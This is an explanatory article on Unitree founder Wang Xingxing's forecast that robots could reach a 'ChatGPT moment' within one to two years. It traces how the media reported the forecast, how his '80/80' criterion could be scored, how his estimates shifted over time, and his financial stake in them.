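# Wang Xingxing's prediction of a "ChatGPT moment" for robots within one to two years

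## What Wang said in Shanghai

On 12 October 2026 Wang Xingxing, founder and chief executive of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said that embodied intelligence might reach its critical point within one or two years if progress is fast. Embodied intelligence is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot. Past the critical point, as Wang uses the term, a robot could enter an unfamiliar place and do most of what people there ask of it in speech or writing. He linked this timing to GPT-7, a model he expects the American company OpenAI to release in 2027. Within days, news outlets in China and abroad reported that robots would have their "ChatGPT moment" in a year or two.

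Wang spoke at the opening of the 26th China International Industry Fair in Shanghai. The fair covered 310,000 square metres and drew more than 3,200 exhibitors from 24 countries and regions, according to *上海：在工博会上感受工业智能化脉动* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua (新华网). The chief engineer of China's industry ministry and a deputy mayor of Shanghai also gave speeches, according to 凤凰网科技's *落实全国先进制造业大会精神，第二十六届中国国际工业博览会今日开幕* (2026). The city launched a manufacturing programme at the ceremony. Its targets for 2028 include 8,000 humanoids in factories, according to 财联社's *上海：推动8000台人形机器人进工厂* (2026). A humanoid is a robot of roughly human build, with arms, a torso and either legs or a wheeled base.

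Wang Xingxing gave his estimate in answer to a moderator during a panel discussion at this ceremony. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, and Xiang Shaoqing, a co-founder of the robotics company Sharpa, were also on the panel. The estimate was therefore an off-the-cuff remark at an official event, without the definitions and reasons that a written forecast would have.

### Wang and Unitree

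Wang comes from Ningbo and founded Unitree in Hangzhou in 2016, when he was 26. *The Robots Cometh*, Campbell's (2026) profile for TIME, follows the company from robot dogs to humanoids, of which the G1 is the flagship. Unitree was already one of the leading sellers in its field when it turned to humanoids in 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution*. It became widely known in early 2025, when its humanoids danced alongside people in the Spring Festival Gala, Chinese state television's Lunar New Year show. The company listed on Shanghai's STAR Market on 19 August 2026, and its shares rose 460% (Fortune, 2026). They fell 11% the next day, according to *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment,' Unitree CEO says*, a Reuters report by Baptista, Park and Chen.

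Unitree focuses more on robot hardware than on AI. In an August 2025 speech, which the newsletter Geopolitechs published in English, Wang argued that robot hardware was already good enough but the AI was not. If he is right, a better AI model from another company can suddenly change the outlook for robots, and Wang reacted to OpenAI's latest model as if it had done so.

He also has a financial interest in the prediction, because his company sells robots and would gain customers if someone else supplied an AI model that worked in all of them. But self-interest doesn't explain his dates well. On 20 August 2026, one day after the company's listing, he gave a markedly slower estimate, and Fortune remarked that it seemed to conflict with the enthusiasm of the investors who had just bought the shares.

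### The remarks

The longest direct quotation is in *宇树王兴兴，最新发声* (黄, 2026), Huang Xinyi's report for the financial newspaper STAR Market Daily. 新浪财经's *王兴兴说最大的错误就是对AI不够相信* (2026) carried the same passage two hours later, with several words changed inside the quotation marks. 澎湃新闻's *宇树科技王兴兴：过去犯的最大的错是不够相信AI* (2026), from the Shanghai news site The Paper, gave its own version of the central sentence. Chinese journalists evidently tidy up speech, so no single word should be relied on too heavily. But all three versions contain "if fast", "one or two years" and "possible".

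Wang started from the pace of AI, which he said brings very large updates every month or two. He said the release of GPT-6 had especially impressed people who work on robots. He meant GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. It is a general-purpose model, meaning a large AI model that learns mainly from text, images and code and was not built for robots. The specialised alternative is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which learns from robot demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. In *GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？*, 胡 (2026) reported for the business news outlet Yicai that GPT-6 Astra set off a wave of testing among robot companies and an argument over which technical route to take.

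Wang said Unitree had joined in, putting the model on "all kinds of robots" for a range of tasks, and that the results were "actually very good". The quotation includes no success rate or details of the tasks and robots. From a chief executive on stage, "very good" could mean that a robot clears a table every time or only on the third attempt, so the remark is weak evidence by itself.

In 黄's version, Wang opens the prediction with "my personal feeling", expects the critical point (临界点) to come relatively quickly, and adds that "if fast" (快的话) it is "possible" even within one or two years. His reason is that GPT-7 comes out next year and "might" (可能) punch straight through (打穿) the problem of embodied intelligence. Wang thus qualified the estimate several times in one sentence, and he gave only its early end. He gave no most likely date and no slowest case, although he had given a slowest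 case in August.

Wang based his one-to-two-year prediction on GPT-7 and on an assumption about its release date, and he presented neither as certain.

Wang was more reserved about large-scale use, for which he said both generalization and efficiency still had to improve. Unitree and other companies were running pilots in factories, and 澎湃新闻 dates Unitree's pilots, which include car plants, to 2024. Generalization means succeeding with tasks, objects and places that the system was not trained or tuned for. Wang had explained the difficulty in an August speech, which 吴 (2026) covered for China Electronics News in *机器人产业最快两三年迎来爆发临界点*. After enough data collection and special training for one fixed setting, he said, many models succeed close to 100% of the time, but the success rate drops steeply when the object or surroundings change.

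Exhibits at the fair fitted this description. *中外机器人比拼“干活”能力 具身智能加快“进厂”步伐* (宋, 2026), a tour of the stands for Shanghai Securities News, reports the robot maker AgiBot's figure that its G2 robots succeeded 99.99% of the time over six days of loading work on a tablet-computer production line. JAKA, another Chinese maker, had a wheeled humanoid working in a car-headlamp factory. The company had cut the robot's time per box from 105 seconds to 28, and the time needed to deploy it in a new setting to 57 days. These are the companies' own numbers, but they illustrate both of Wang's terms. The time per box is a measure of efficiency, while the 57 days reflect poor generalization, since a robot that generalized well could start work in a new place almost at once.

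Wang thought it "very possible" that the industry would solve both problems "in the next few years". This seems inconsistent with his prediction that the critical point would come in one or two years, because the critical point consists mostly of generalization. He may have meant that a robot can pass the critical point while still failing too often and working too slowly for most employers. That reading fits his criterion, under which success at about 80% of tasks in about 80% of unfamiliar settings would be enough. Or he may have been speaking loosely. Either way, he did not say that mass use would come within one or two years.

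Wang said commercial services might adopt robots somewhat faster than industry, according to 黄, and that both would do so before homes, according to 澎湃新闻. As an example of commercial service, Xiang cited a Sharpa robot that makes ice cream in a Shanghai branch of the chain DQ, and he announced a plan for the company to place 30,000 robots in restaurants, shops and hotels. A robot that repeats the same steps at a shop counter needs to generalize less than one working in a home. Xiang said the next goal was a robot that customers could use after collecting a little data and training it briefly. Such a robot still couldn't work from instructions alone.

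The panel also discussed where the computing should happen, which matters for any plan to run robots with a model of GPT's size. Wang said that AI for movement needs relatively little computing power and can run on the robot itself, while decision-making and large deployments have to rely on remote data centres (the cloud). Xiang agreed that this is true for now, but said the computing should sit as close to the robot as possible, because a robot interacts with the world in real time and needs short delays. He still expected most of the "thinking" to stay in the cloud for another three to five years, according to 金融界's *王兴兴坦言过去十几年最大错误是对AI相信不太够，判断具身智能临界点最快一两年内到来* (2026).

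Many Chinese editors took their headline from a more personal remark by Wang, that his biggest mistake of the past decade and more was not believing in AI enough. He said his belief was growing every year, and that he wants AI to take over much of the work of programming and training robots at his own company. The remark also helps explain his estimate, since someone who thinks he has underrated AI for over ten years will raise his expectations. He may be right to do so, but his past underestimates are little evidence about robots.

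### Where the "ChatGPT moment" comes from

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It was an instant hit and made AI a household term, according to *Humanoid robots still lack AI technology, Unitree CEO says* (2025), a Bloomberg report published in The Star. In 2023 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called ChatGPT the "iPhone moment" of AI, and people in technology and finance then began to use ChatGPT itself as the yardstick and speak of a "ChatGPT moment", according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026).

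The meaning of "ChatGPT moment" is less settled. That article, from October, defines it as a turning point at which a technology moves from concept to widespread adoption. Three months earlier, China Daily (2026) had described it as a sudden breakthrough that brings a niche technology into public consciousness and lets ordinary people feel its practical value. A technology can make such a breakthrough without being widely adopted. The difference hardly mattered for ChatGPT, because anyone with a browser could try it on the day of its release. A robot has to be built, bought and repaired, so months or years can pass between a convincing demonstration and common use.

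Wang has used the phrase to mean both adoption and a technical threshold. In June 2025 he spoke of the moment when humanoids "will truly enter workplaces and homes" (Ngo, 2025, *China's Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing*). By August 2026 he was defining it by what a robot can do in unfamiliar settings. He linked the two meanings by suggesting that full-scale popularization would begin once robots reached that level, according to Asia Business Daily's *Unitree Chairman*. He therefore gave some encouragement to the journalists who confused capability with adoption in October.

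### How the wording changed

Chinese reports began dropping Wang's hedges the day he spoke. 黄 quotes him as saying that GPT-7 "might" break the problem open, but 澎湃新闻 paraphrases him as expecting that it "very likely" will. Wang thought it very possible to overcome the obstacles to mass use in the next few years. *宇树王兴兴：过去犯的最大错误是对AI还不够相信* (胡, 2026), Yicai's first short dispatch at noon, reports that they "will" be overcome. Two days later 宋 replaced "critical point" with "ChatGPT moment" and wrote that it was arriving at an accelerating pace, but kept the qualifier "at the fastest". *宇树科技王兴兴：目前物理AI已经看到被击穿的苗头* (界面, 2026) reports that Wang used the phrase himself on 22 October, when he also widened the range to "1-2 years or 2-3 years". The substitution is therefore fair to him, though many readers understand the term to mean mass adoption.

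English coverage turned 2027, the year Wang expects GPT-7, into the year of the breakthrough. TechRadar, drawing on the South China Morning Post, ran the headline *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*, with the added claim that GPT-7 would be "powering" the ChatGPT moment. One to two years from October 2026 is October 2027 to October 2028, so the headline fits Wang's estimate only if robots cross the threshold within months of the model's release. The quotation further down is more cautious, with Wang saying "It's possible that, say, a GPT-7 model" could solve the problem. The word "say" is missing from the Chinese versions. If Wang used some equivalent, he was offering GPT-7 as an example of what the next generation of models might do, and the prediction depends less on one company's product than the headlines suggest.

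China Daily's headline had the moment "arriving in 1-2 yrs", but the article below it had only that it "could come within a year or two". The newspaper also stated as fact that GPT-7 is "due out next year", while the other reports of the session attribute that timing to Wang. Because the article defines the ChatGPT moment as widespread adoption, a hurried reader will conclude that robots will be in widespread use by 2028, although it also quotes Wang on why large-scale application is not ready.

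A Spanish example shows how quickly this can happen, though it concerns his August estimate. On the morning of 20 August, a Paraguayan newspaper site carried EFE's *La china Unitree sitúa en entre 2 y 10 años* (2026), which gave his full range of two to ten years in its headline. By the afternoon, the site carried another version by EFE (2026), with a headline saying that humanoids "will reach" 80% effectiveness in two years. The summary still gave the range as "two to ten", but the headline omitted the ten-year estimate and the condition that the robot must succeed in places unknown to it.

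### The argument behind the date

With the hedges restored, Wang's remarks amount to a chain of claims, some of which he stated and some of which he needs:

1. GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI did not build for robots, already controls them well.
2. General-purpose models keep improving at their recent pace, and GPT-7 arrives in 2027.
3. The improvement carries over to physical work, so that robots cope with new objects and rooms and act fast enough to be useful.
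4. Robots then pass the critical point, perhaps as early as late 2027 or 2028.
5. Businesses and later households buy them in large numbers.

Only the claim about GPT-6 Astra concerns something that already exists, and experiments can check it directly. Wang's argument depends mostly on better models leading to better physical work. A model can become much stronger at mathematics or programming without getting better at gripping a cup, and China Daily reports that Wang himself sees matching the inputs and outputs of AI models to physical robots as the biggest challenge. Mass purchases also depend on price, safety and reliability, not just intelligence, and he did not say when they would happen.

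Wang He, the founder of the Beijing robot company Galbot, told China Daily in July, before GPT-6 Astra came out, that humanoids could have their ChatGPT moment by the end of 2028. He based this on how fast companies are accumulating data and on the convergence of their models. On that view, robots could reach that point on Wang Xingxing's schedule even if GPT-7 is late or is no better than GPT-6 at controlling robot hands.

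## What would count as the "ChatGPT moment"

Wang Xingxing's fastest case and Wang He's forecast both put the ChatGPT moment no later than 2028, but the agreement means little unless they have the same event in mind. Wang Xingxing has at least given a criterion, which is success at about 80% of tasks in about 80% of unfamiliar settings. This 80/80 test could become a measurement with some work, but for now it is vague enough that two honest judges could watch the same robot for a week and disagree about whether it had passed.

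### From a bottle of water to 80/80

*Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (Liu and Qiao, 2025) reports that at a Beijing conference in August 2025, Wang described the moment as a robot smoothly handing a bottle of water to one person sitting in a large group, in a place it did not know. In his speech there, translated in Geopolitechs' *Current Robot‘s Embodied AI Remain Inadequate* (2025), he said that tidying an unfamiliar room after a simple command would also count. The water task is harder than it sounds, since the robot has to work out who is meant, grip the bottle, get through the crowd and let go at the right moment. But a robot that managed it once in front of cameras would satisfy the description, even if its maker had rehearsed for weeks in similar rooms.

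Wang first gave a percentage in November 2025, at a forum in Shanghai. He hoped that his company or "some laboratory anywhere in the world" would build a robot that completed about 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar everyday setting, according to EHangzhou's *We have been advancing robots that 'truly work,' says Unitree Robotics founder* (2025). City News Service's headline, *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence*, presents this as a definition, though Wang had introduced it as a simple idea that was not necessarily precise.

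*王兴兴:我们一直在推进让机器人“真的干活”* (陈, 张 and colleagues, 2025) has the longest Chinese quotation from that speech, which includes more conditions. The place and objects are new to the robot, and it has not been trained for the setting in advance. Someone asks it to fetch a glass of water or take something to a journalist. Wang said a success rate of about 80% under these conditions would basically amount to the ChatGPT moment. Within a few sentences, he had moved from a share of tasks to a success rate, which is a different quantity.

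Wang added the second 80% within weeks. *宇树科技CEO王兴兴:具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”或在未来一两年到来* (纯钧, 2025) reported in December that he had told state television about a "double 80%", meaning a success rate of 80% in 80% of unfamiliar environments. *China’s Robotics Firms Race Toward Industry ‘ChatGPT Moment’* (Ning, 2026) and *宇树王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”有望最快两三年内到来* (IT之家, 2026) both record him using it again in March 2026. The second 80% makes the test easier, because the robot may now fail completely in a fifth of unfamiliar environments.

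Reports of his speech on 20 August 2026 differ on whether he gave one percentage or two. 金融界's *王兴兴：具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”最快2到3年 最慢5到10年到来* (2026) has both. 高 (2026), in *王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”最快两三年到来*, quotes him with only one, about 80% of daily tasks in any unfamiliar environment, such as a home. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in English in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*, also gives only one. 鞭牛士's *王兴兴预判具身智能拐点* (2026) adds that the robot must work independently, and that nobody may customise or adjust it for the home beforehand.

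On 22 October, ten days after the Shanghai panel, Wang again defined the moment with two percentages, but now the robot had to complete about 80% of the "main tasks" (主要任务), according to 财经网's *王兴兴谈具身智能GPT时刻挑战* (2026). Since he keeps returning to the two-percentage version, it is the fair one to judge his prediction by.

### What the percentages add up to

Suppose a robot visits 100 homes and receives 100 requests in each. Taken literally, the test requires it to complete at least 80 requests in each of at least 80 homes. It could fail every request in the other 20 homes and still pass, so the minimum is 80 × 80 = 6,400 of the 10,000 requests, or 64%.

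Someone who hears "80%" may instead expect an average of 8,000 completed requests. A robot could reach that average by completing every request in 80 homes and none in the other 20. A robot that completes 85 requests in half of the homes and 75 in the other half also averages 80%, but it fails the literal test because only half of the homes reach the required level. The literal reading suits Wang's purpose better because he wants to know how many new places a robot would be useful in.

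The slip from "80% of tasks" to "80% success rate" also changes the standard. A robot that always completes 80 out of 100 kinds of chores and always fails at the other 20 scores 80%, and so does one that completes every kind four times out of five. The first robot's owner soon learns which chores not to ask for, but the second robot's owner has to check every job.

### What the wording leaves open

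Wang has not said which tasks count. His usual examples are fetching water and tidying a room, which differ greatly in difficulty. A list of mostly fetching and carrying would be much easier than one that included laundry and cooking, and because the word "main" is undefined, whoever draws up the list could leave out the hard tasks. The choice of settings matters as much, since a manufacturer could pick bright rooms with wide doors and little clutter.

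Wang's wording sets no speed requirement, so a robot could take an hour to bring a glass of water and still pass. Gao Jiyang, another robotics founder, judges the maturity of robot models by speed, precision and generalization, according to 中国电子报 (2026), and he puts current robots at 70–80% of human efficiency. But Wang is stricter than Gao about preparation. Gao measures generalization by how much extra training a robot needs to learn a new job. This is currently about ten hours for one long task, and he hopes for one hour next year. A robot that needed even that hour would fail Wang's test, at least in the version that rules out advance adjustment.

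It is also unclear whether a robot may try again after a mistake, whether a person may step in, and whether a finished task counts if the robot broke a plate while doing it. Under Wang's November wording, one successful laboratory would be enough. But he hasn't said whether a single machine must do all the tasks or whether a company could use a different robot for each kind of task.

Allowing retries can make an 80% success rate much easier to reach. Suppose a chore has ten steps, such as finding a cup, opening a tap and filling the cup, and each step succeeds or fails independently. To finish the chore 80% of the time, the robot must complete each step about 97.8% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 60% of the time, and at 90% only 35%. If the robot can retry each failed step once, a success rate of 85% per attempt is enough, because both attempts fail only about 2% of the time.

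Real steps are not independent, and a robot cannot fix every failure by trying again, for example when it has shattered a cup. The calculation still explains why a robot that grips objects well in short demonstrations can do badly at whole chores, and why noticing its own mistakes would help it so much.

### Why a demonstration cannot settle it

Suppose Unitree shows a robot completing 16 of 20 requests in an unfamiliar apartment. That is exactly 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate, by the common Wilson method, runs from 58% to 92%. The interval narrows to 71% to 87% with 80 successes in 100 trials, and to 76% to 84% with 320 in 400. These figures also assume that the trials are a fair sample, which a company's selected videos are not. Twenty requests in one apartment are also very weak evidence of how the robot would perform in another.

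Researchers have the same difficulty. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), by the Joint Research Team, even short robot trials typically have too few repetitions to reliably tell one control system from another. The team tested GPT-6 Astra on existing benchmarks and real robots, then proposed a different kind of household test.

### A household test with a running clock

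The team's first principle is that tasks should be based on what people need and worded as people would ask for them. Existing benchmarks mostly specify a fixed end state. In one simulated chore, cooking bacon, the robot succeeds as soon as every slice is cooked and the refrigerator is open, even if the bacon is burned or the stove is still on. A request such as "make breakfast" has many acceptable results, some better than others, so the team would grade how good the result is.

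In the sample specification, toast earns 0.5, egg and toast 0.8, and egg, toast and coffee 1.0. The resident leaves in 15 minutes, so breakfast keeps its full value until then and loses it steadily afterwards, reaching zero at 30 minutes. If the judge multiplies the food score by the time score, toast served on time scores 0.5 and a complete breakfast served after 25 minutes scores 0.33. The numbers are illustrative, but most people in a hurry would agree with the ranking.

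The specification also contains duties that the resident never mentions. The robot must close the refrigerator within a minute of opening it, turn off an empty burner within two minutes and dry a wet floor within five. The judge has to watch the whole episode to enforce these limits. In the team's prototype, a simulated one-bedroom apartment, GPT-6 Astra left the refrigerator open for almost eight minutes, and a check at the end would have missed this because the door was closed by then.

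The second principle is that the robot gets no demonstrations from the home or of the particular tasks. It has to find out how the toaster works, and the time it spends exploring counts. What it learns may carry over from one request to the next, but not to another home. This is close to Wang's condition that the robot has never seen the place, but it also addresses a point he left out, that the home is no longer unfamiliar on the robot's third day there.

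Under the third principle, the world keeps moving while the model computes. Most simulators pause instead, which makes a slow model look more capable than it is. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of tabletop tasks, the standard limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot motion, while GPT-6 Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing.

The proposal cannot replace the 80/80 test because it has no pass mark and a single apartment cannot show how a robot copes with many homes. But it does supply most of what is missing from Wang's phrase "complete a task". Judging success would be hard to automate, so people would have to do it for now. The team cites a finding that AI models that judge success from images reach at most 60% balanced accuracy on assembly work, where guessing would give 50%.

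### A passing score and a surge of users

ChatGPT did not have to pass such a test. It gained users faster than any earlier consumer application, according to lecture slides by 胡 (2025) of Sichuan University. People tried it, found it useful despite its errors and told others. Commentators have since looked for the equivalent in robotics, self-driving cars, music and video. The Algorithmic Bridge's *A ChatGPT Moment for Everything* makes fun of this habit.

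Wang's criterion differs because a robot could meet it in a laboratory without having any customers. According to 纯钧, he chose it because ChatGPT had transformed the public's idea of what AI could do, and he thinks 80/80 would show generality without requiring perfection. That is a reasonable standard for a technical breakthrough, but it looks low for a product. A wrong answer from a chatbot often wastes a minute of the reader's time, but a robot that fails at one chore in five may leave broken glass or a running tap.

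Wang said in an interview on 22 October that demand might be on the order of a million robots in the first year after a breakthrough (央视财经, *王兴兴接受央视采访*, 2026). If robots passed the 80/80 test in 2028 but hardly anyone bought one, he would have been wrong about the market even though he was right about the capability.

### A version that could be scored

Scoring the test requires choosing an answer to each open question before the robot arrives. The choices below keep Wang's two percentages and his conditions on preparation. They take the running clock and the unstated duties from the household proposal. The time limit and the sample sizes are judgement calls.

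| Open question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Settings | An organisation independent of the manufacturer draws 100 homes at random from a pool of volunteers. |
| Tasks | Residents list chores before they see the robot. The organisation draws 20 per home from those that a person could finish in ten minutes. |
| Preparation | The manufacturer gets no data from the home and makes no adjustments. The robot may remember what it learns until it leaves. |
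| Time | The robot has three times as long as the resident would need, including the time it spends thinking. |
| Retries and help | The robot may retry within the time limit and ask one question. Any other human help, including remote control, makes the attempt a failure. |
| Damage and duties | An attempt fails if the robot breaks something, hurts someone, or leaves a tap running or a refrigerator open. |
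| Robot | The same model with the same software works in every home. |
| Pass mark | The robot completes at least 16 of 20 requests in at least 80 of the 100 homes. |

This makes 2,000 requests of at most half an hour each, or up to 1,000 hours of work. Ten identical robots could finish in 100 hours each, which a large robot maker could afford. The pass mark is slightly stricter than it looks, because 20 requests measure a robot's success rate in one home only roughly. A robot with a true success rate of exactly 80% everywhere would score at least 16 out of 20 in only about 63 of the 100 homes. It would need a true rate of about 84% to reach that score in 80 homes. With a result of 80 homes, the 95% interval for the share of homes would still run from 71% to 87%, so a narrow pass or failure would call for a second round in new homes.

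## How Wang's estimate has moved

Wang has estimated at least ten times in just under sixteen months when the ChatGPT moment will arrive, mostly on stage at conferences. Because "in two years" means a different date each time he says it, the table converts each estimate into a calendar window counted from the day he spoke. His description of the milestone also changed slightly in November 2025, when he first gave percentages.

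| Date and place | Wang's estimate | Window |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2025, Beijing | One to three years, five at the latest | August 2026 to August 2028, August 2030 at the latest |
| Reported December 2025, state television | One to two years | December 2026 to December 2027 |
| March and April 2026 | Two to three years | Spring 2028 to spring 2029 |
| 22 July 2026, Xi'an | Two to three years at the fastest | July 2028 to July 2029 |
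| 20 August 2026, Beijing | Two to three years at the fastest, five to ten at the slowest | August 2028 to August 2029 at the fastest, August 2031 to August 2036 at the slowest |
| 24 September 2026, Hangzhou | "The next few years" | No definite dates |
| 12 October 2026, Shanghai | One to two years, if fast | October 2027 to October 2028 |
| 22 October 2026, Hangzhou | One to two years, or two to three | October 2027 to October 2029 |
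| 4 November 2026, Wuzhen | Most likely next year | 2027 |
| 30 November 2026, Beijing | Next year if fast, very probably next year or the year after | 2027 to 2028 |

Reports of the first speech give different estimates. Bloomberg's article in The Star gives one to three years. *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years* (zhangxinyue, 2025) also gives one to three years in the text, despite its headline. A year later, Quiroz-Gutierrez recalled the estimate as five years at the latest. Wang probably said that he hoped for one to three years and that it would take five at most.

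The December entry comes from the headline of 纯钧's report. By spring the estimate had lengthened to two to three years, according to both IT之家's March report and CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026). Yicai's *宇树科技王兴兴：具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”有望最快在两三年内到来* (2026) gives the same figure for July, qualified by "at the fastest".

Between the two August speeches, a year apart, Wang's earliest date slipped by two years and his latest by six. In October he shortened his fastest case by a year, to one year. The new window still opens fourteen months later than the one he gave in August 2025.

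This doesn't prove him wrong, because his first window runs until August 2028 and overlaps with the October one. But his estimates contradict each other. In November he called 2027 the most likely year for a breakthrough, which is before the earliest date that in August 2026 he thought possible. Shifts that large give little reason to trust any single estimate to within a year.

Wang's confidence has grown more than his dates have moved. On 12 October he said the critical point was "possible" within one or two years if progress was fast. By 4 November he said it would "most likely" (大概率) come in 2027, according to 中国新闻网's *王兴兴：明年将是机器人行业临界点* (2026). On 30 November he called the probability of meeting the 80/80 test in 2027 or 2028 "very large", as quoted in 中国经营报's *时隔三个月 王兴兴大幅提前机器人应用时间表* (2026). 每经网's *王兴兴：未来几年，机器人在家庭场景的落地空间和发展速度，可能会超过其他行业* (2026) has the milder "very hopeful" for the same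 two years.

Some coverage makes the change since August look larger than it was. 华尔街见闻's *宇树评级从“低配”升至“增持”！* (2026) contrasts August's "up to ten years" with October's one to three, but the first was his slowest case and the second is his expected range. His fast case moved by only a year. On 22 October he allowed for three years, which would end in October 2029, slightly later than August's fast window. The larger change is that he stopped mentioning a slow case.

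### What changed his mind

In August 2025, Wang thought the industry knew which direction to take but had not yet reached its goal. According to zhangxinyue, he complained that robotics companies paid too much attention to data and too little to model architecture. The short news items from spring and July 2026 do not explain why his estimate became longer.

He did give reasons on 20 August 2026, based partly on Unitree's own trials. According to 澎湃新闻, the company had tried its G1 humanoid in factories, meeting rooms and medical settings. The robot could do some assembly and tidying, but it was slower than a person and usually needed new data and training for a new task.

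Wang also explained why robots fail where chatbots succeed. A language model's input and output are both digital code, so almost no information is lost. A robot measures the world through imperfect sensors and acts through imperfect motors, and small errors build up each time it senses and moves. In 高's account of the speech, a robot's camera may show the hand about to close on an object when the hand is a few millimetres or centimetres off, and the grasp fails. Even so, Wang considered a solution inevitable within the next few years and said progress might be faster than he estimated.

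OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two weeks after that speech. On 24 September, three weeks after the release, Wang still expected the turning point only "in the next few years" and again blamed errors of a few millimetres, according to 财联社's *王兴兴发声，事关机器人核心瓶颈* (2026). He gave the one-to-two-year estimate on 12 October, when he also described Unitree's tests of the model on its robots. Those tests may have influenced him more than the release did, or he may have written the September speech earlier and not updated it.

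He explained the change himself on 22 October, saying there had been signs of a breakthrough in physical AI since the release of GPT-6, 界面 reported. The columnist 鸿辰 (2026), in *宇树王兴兴到底在“怕什么”？*, thinks the model impressed Wang because it could control a robot for some tasks without any training, whereas collecting data and tuning usually takes weeks or months. This is an outsider's interpretation, but it fits Wang's August speech, in which one of his main complaints was the need to retrain for every new task.

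On 30 November Wang said the best AI models were already very good at working out what needs doing in a home or office. He said nobody had solved "the last few millimetres" well, meaning the errors between sensor, model and machine that a robot has to correct as it moves. He said this problem had a very high chance of being solved within one or two years. He has named much the same obstacle since August, and his estimate became shorter because he expects someone to solve it sooner. He hasn't published any measurement showing that the errors are shrinking.

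In November he also pointed to AI systems that write and train their successors, and to Unitree's attempt to do the same for robots. He had already described that plan in August, when his estimate was longer, so it can't explain the change by itself.

### Tidying a room by the end of 2027

On 22 October Wang made a second forecast, with an earlier deadline. He said that if progress is fast, robots might carry out tasks such as tidying a room on instruction by the end of 2026 or in 2027, according to 财经网. The report leaves open whether the room must be new to the robot, how long the robot may take and how tidy the room has to be.

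If any tidying counts, this is hardly a forecast, because the G1 had already done some in meeting rooms by August. Wang may instead have meant that a robot could tidy a room it had never seen, with no training for it, but that was his example of the ChatGPT moment in August 2025. He would then have been predicting the milestone for as early as December 2026 in the same speech in which he put it one to three years away. He probably meant something in between, such as a robot that can tidy many rooms but not yet do most other chores.

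In his speech of 30 November, Wang said that robots still needed training when they entered a new setting. The strict version of his forecast had therefore not come true with a month of 2026 left, but the 2027 part was still open. Unitree's AI team is testing robots in home settings, according to China Daily, so the company may be the first to offer evidence.

Zhu Kai, who manages a training centre for humanoids, told 中国经营报 that teaching a robot one simple action in one setting by the conventional method takes about 1,000 recorded examples, and two to three weeks from the first recording to a working robot. A tidy-up involving 20 such actions would require 20,000 examples for a single room if nothing carried over between them. Some skills do carry over, and Wang hopes a general-purpose model will make most of this work unnecessary. If it doesn't, better data collection alone is unlikely to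 get robots working in unfamiliar rooms by the end of 2027.

Wang also changed his view of homes that autumn. On 22 October he still expected commercial services to adopt robots faster than homes or factories. On 30 November he said homes might overtake other sectors in the next few years, according to 财联社's *王兴兴最新判断：家庭机器人是下一站* (2026). The two views are compatible if he now expects robots will soon need no training for each new place, which would let them work in a very large number of homes.

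### His interest in the forecast

Unitree sold its shares at 150.80 yuan each, and they opened at 1,100 yuan on 19 August, according to 财新网's *宇树科技七日狂飙65%触发异动 公司提示风险* (2026). They closed at about 844 yuan, 460% above the issue price. The company had raised $900 million at a valuation of $9 billion, and its market value was $66 billion once trading opened, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

Wang gave his most cautious forecast the next day. The shares fell about 19% that day, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Baptista and colleagues reported an 11% fall, presumably from earlier in the day. The shares would probably have fallen somewhat whatever he said, because they had risen so far and had already opened 6.51% lower. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Reuters that Wang was "notably sober" compared with the mood around the conference and the listing.

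The shares kept falling into October. JPMorgan began its coverage with a target price of 300 yuan and an "underweight" rating, which advises investors to hold less of a share than its weight in the market index. 斯马克开源's *信仰加速，估值刹车* (2026), a sceptical commentary on the site 钛媒体, contrasts that rating with Wang's optimism in Shanghai. If Wang hoped to lift the price on 12 October, he did not succeed at first. The shares closed at 436.63 yuan on 13 October and at 404.03 on 15 October, their lowest close since the listing.

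They then rose more than 65% in seven trading days. The later prices imply that they were already about 27% above the low before Wang spoke in Hangzhou on 22 October. They gained only 0.97% on the day of the speech but 20% the day after, and 财新网 ran a headline that paired the jump with his remark that general-purpose models might "punch through" physical AI. The speech may well have contributed to the rally, but the rally had begun before it.

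On 25 October JPMorgan raised its rating of Unitree by two steps to "overweight" and its December 2027 target price to 995 yuan, 59% above the previous close. Its analysts had left the Shanghai fair unconvinced because robot makers' orders still came mostly from researchers, software developers and small pilots. They changed their minds after the Hangzhou conference and cited Wang's shorter estimate, 华尔街见闻 reports. They also cited the technical progress shown there and how quickly Unitree was bringing out a new robot, the H2-X, according to 中国基金报's *宇树科技大涨，重返3200亿元市值* (2026).

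JPMorgan left its forecast of Unitree's humanoid sales in 2026 unchanged and raised the one for 2027 by about a fifth, but it raised the one for 2028 from 41,552 robots to 111,554. Its target price is 30 times the revenue it expects in 2028. If the growth came a year late, and revenue in 2028 only reached the level JPMorgan expects for 2027, the same multiple would give about 363 yuan per share, more than 600 yuan below the target.

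Wang therefore has a strong incentive to sound optimistic. JPMorgan's upgrade relies partly on his estimate, so it is poor independent support for it. STAR Market Daily's *小摩：人形机器人及实体AI进入加速执行阶段* (2026) reports that the bank raised its target again in late November. Unitree was more careful than its founder. After the rally met the stock exchange's definition of abnormal trading, the company urged investors to be cautious about the commercial prospects of humanoids, according to CNA's *China's Unitree Robotics shares surge over 60% in less than two weeks* (2026).

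The incentive fits the timing of his first optimistic forecast, which came a month after Unitree began preparing its listing in July 2025. But he lengthened the estimate as the share sale approached, when optimism would have helped most.

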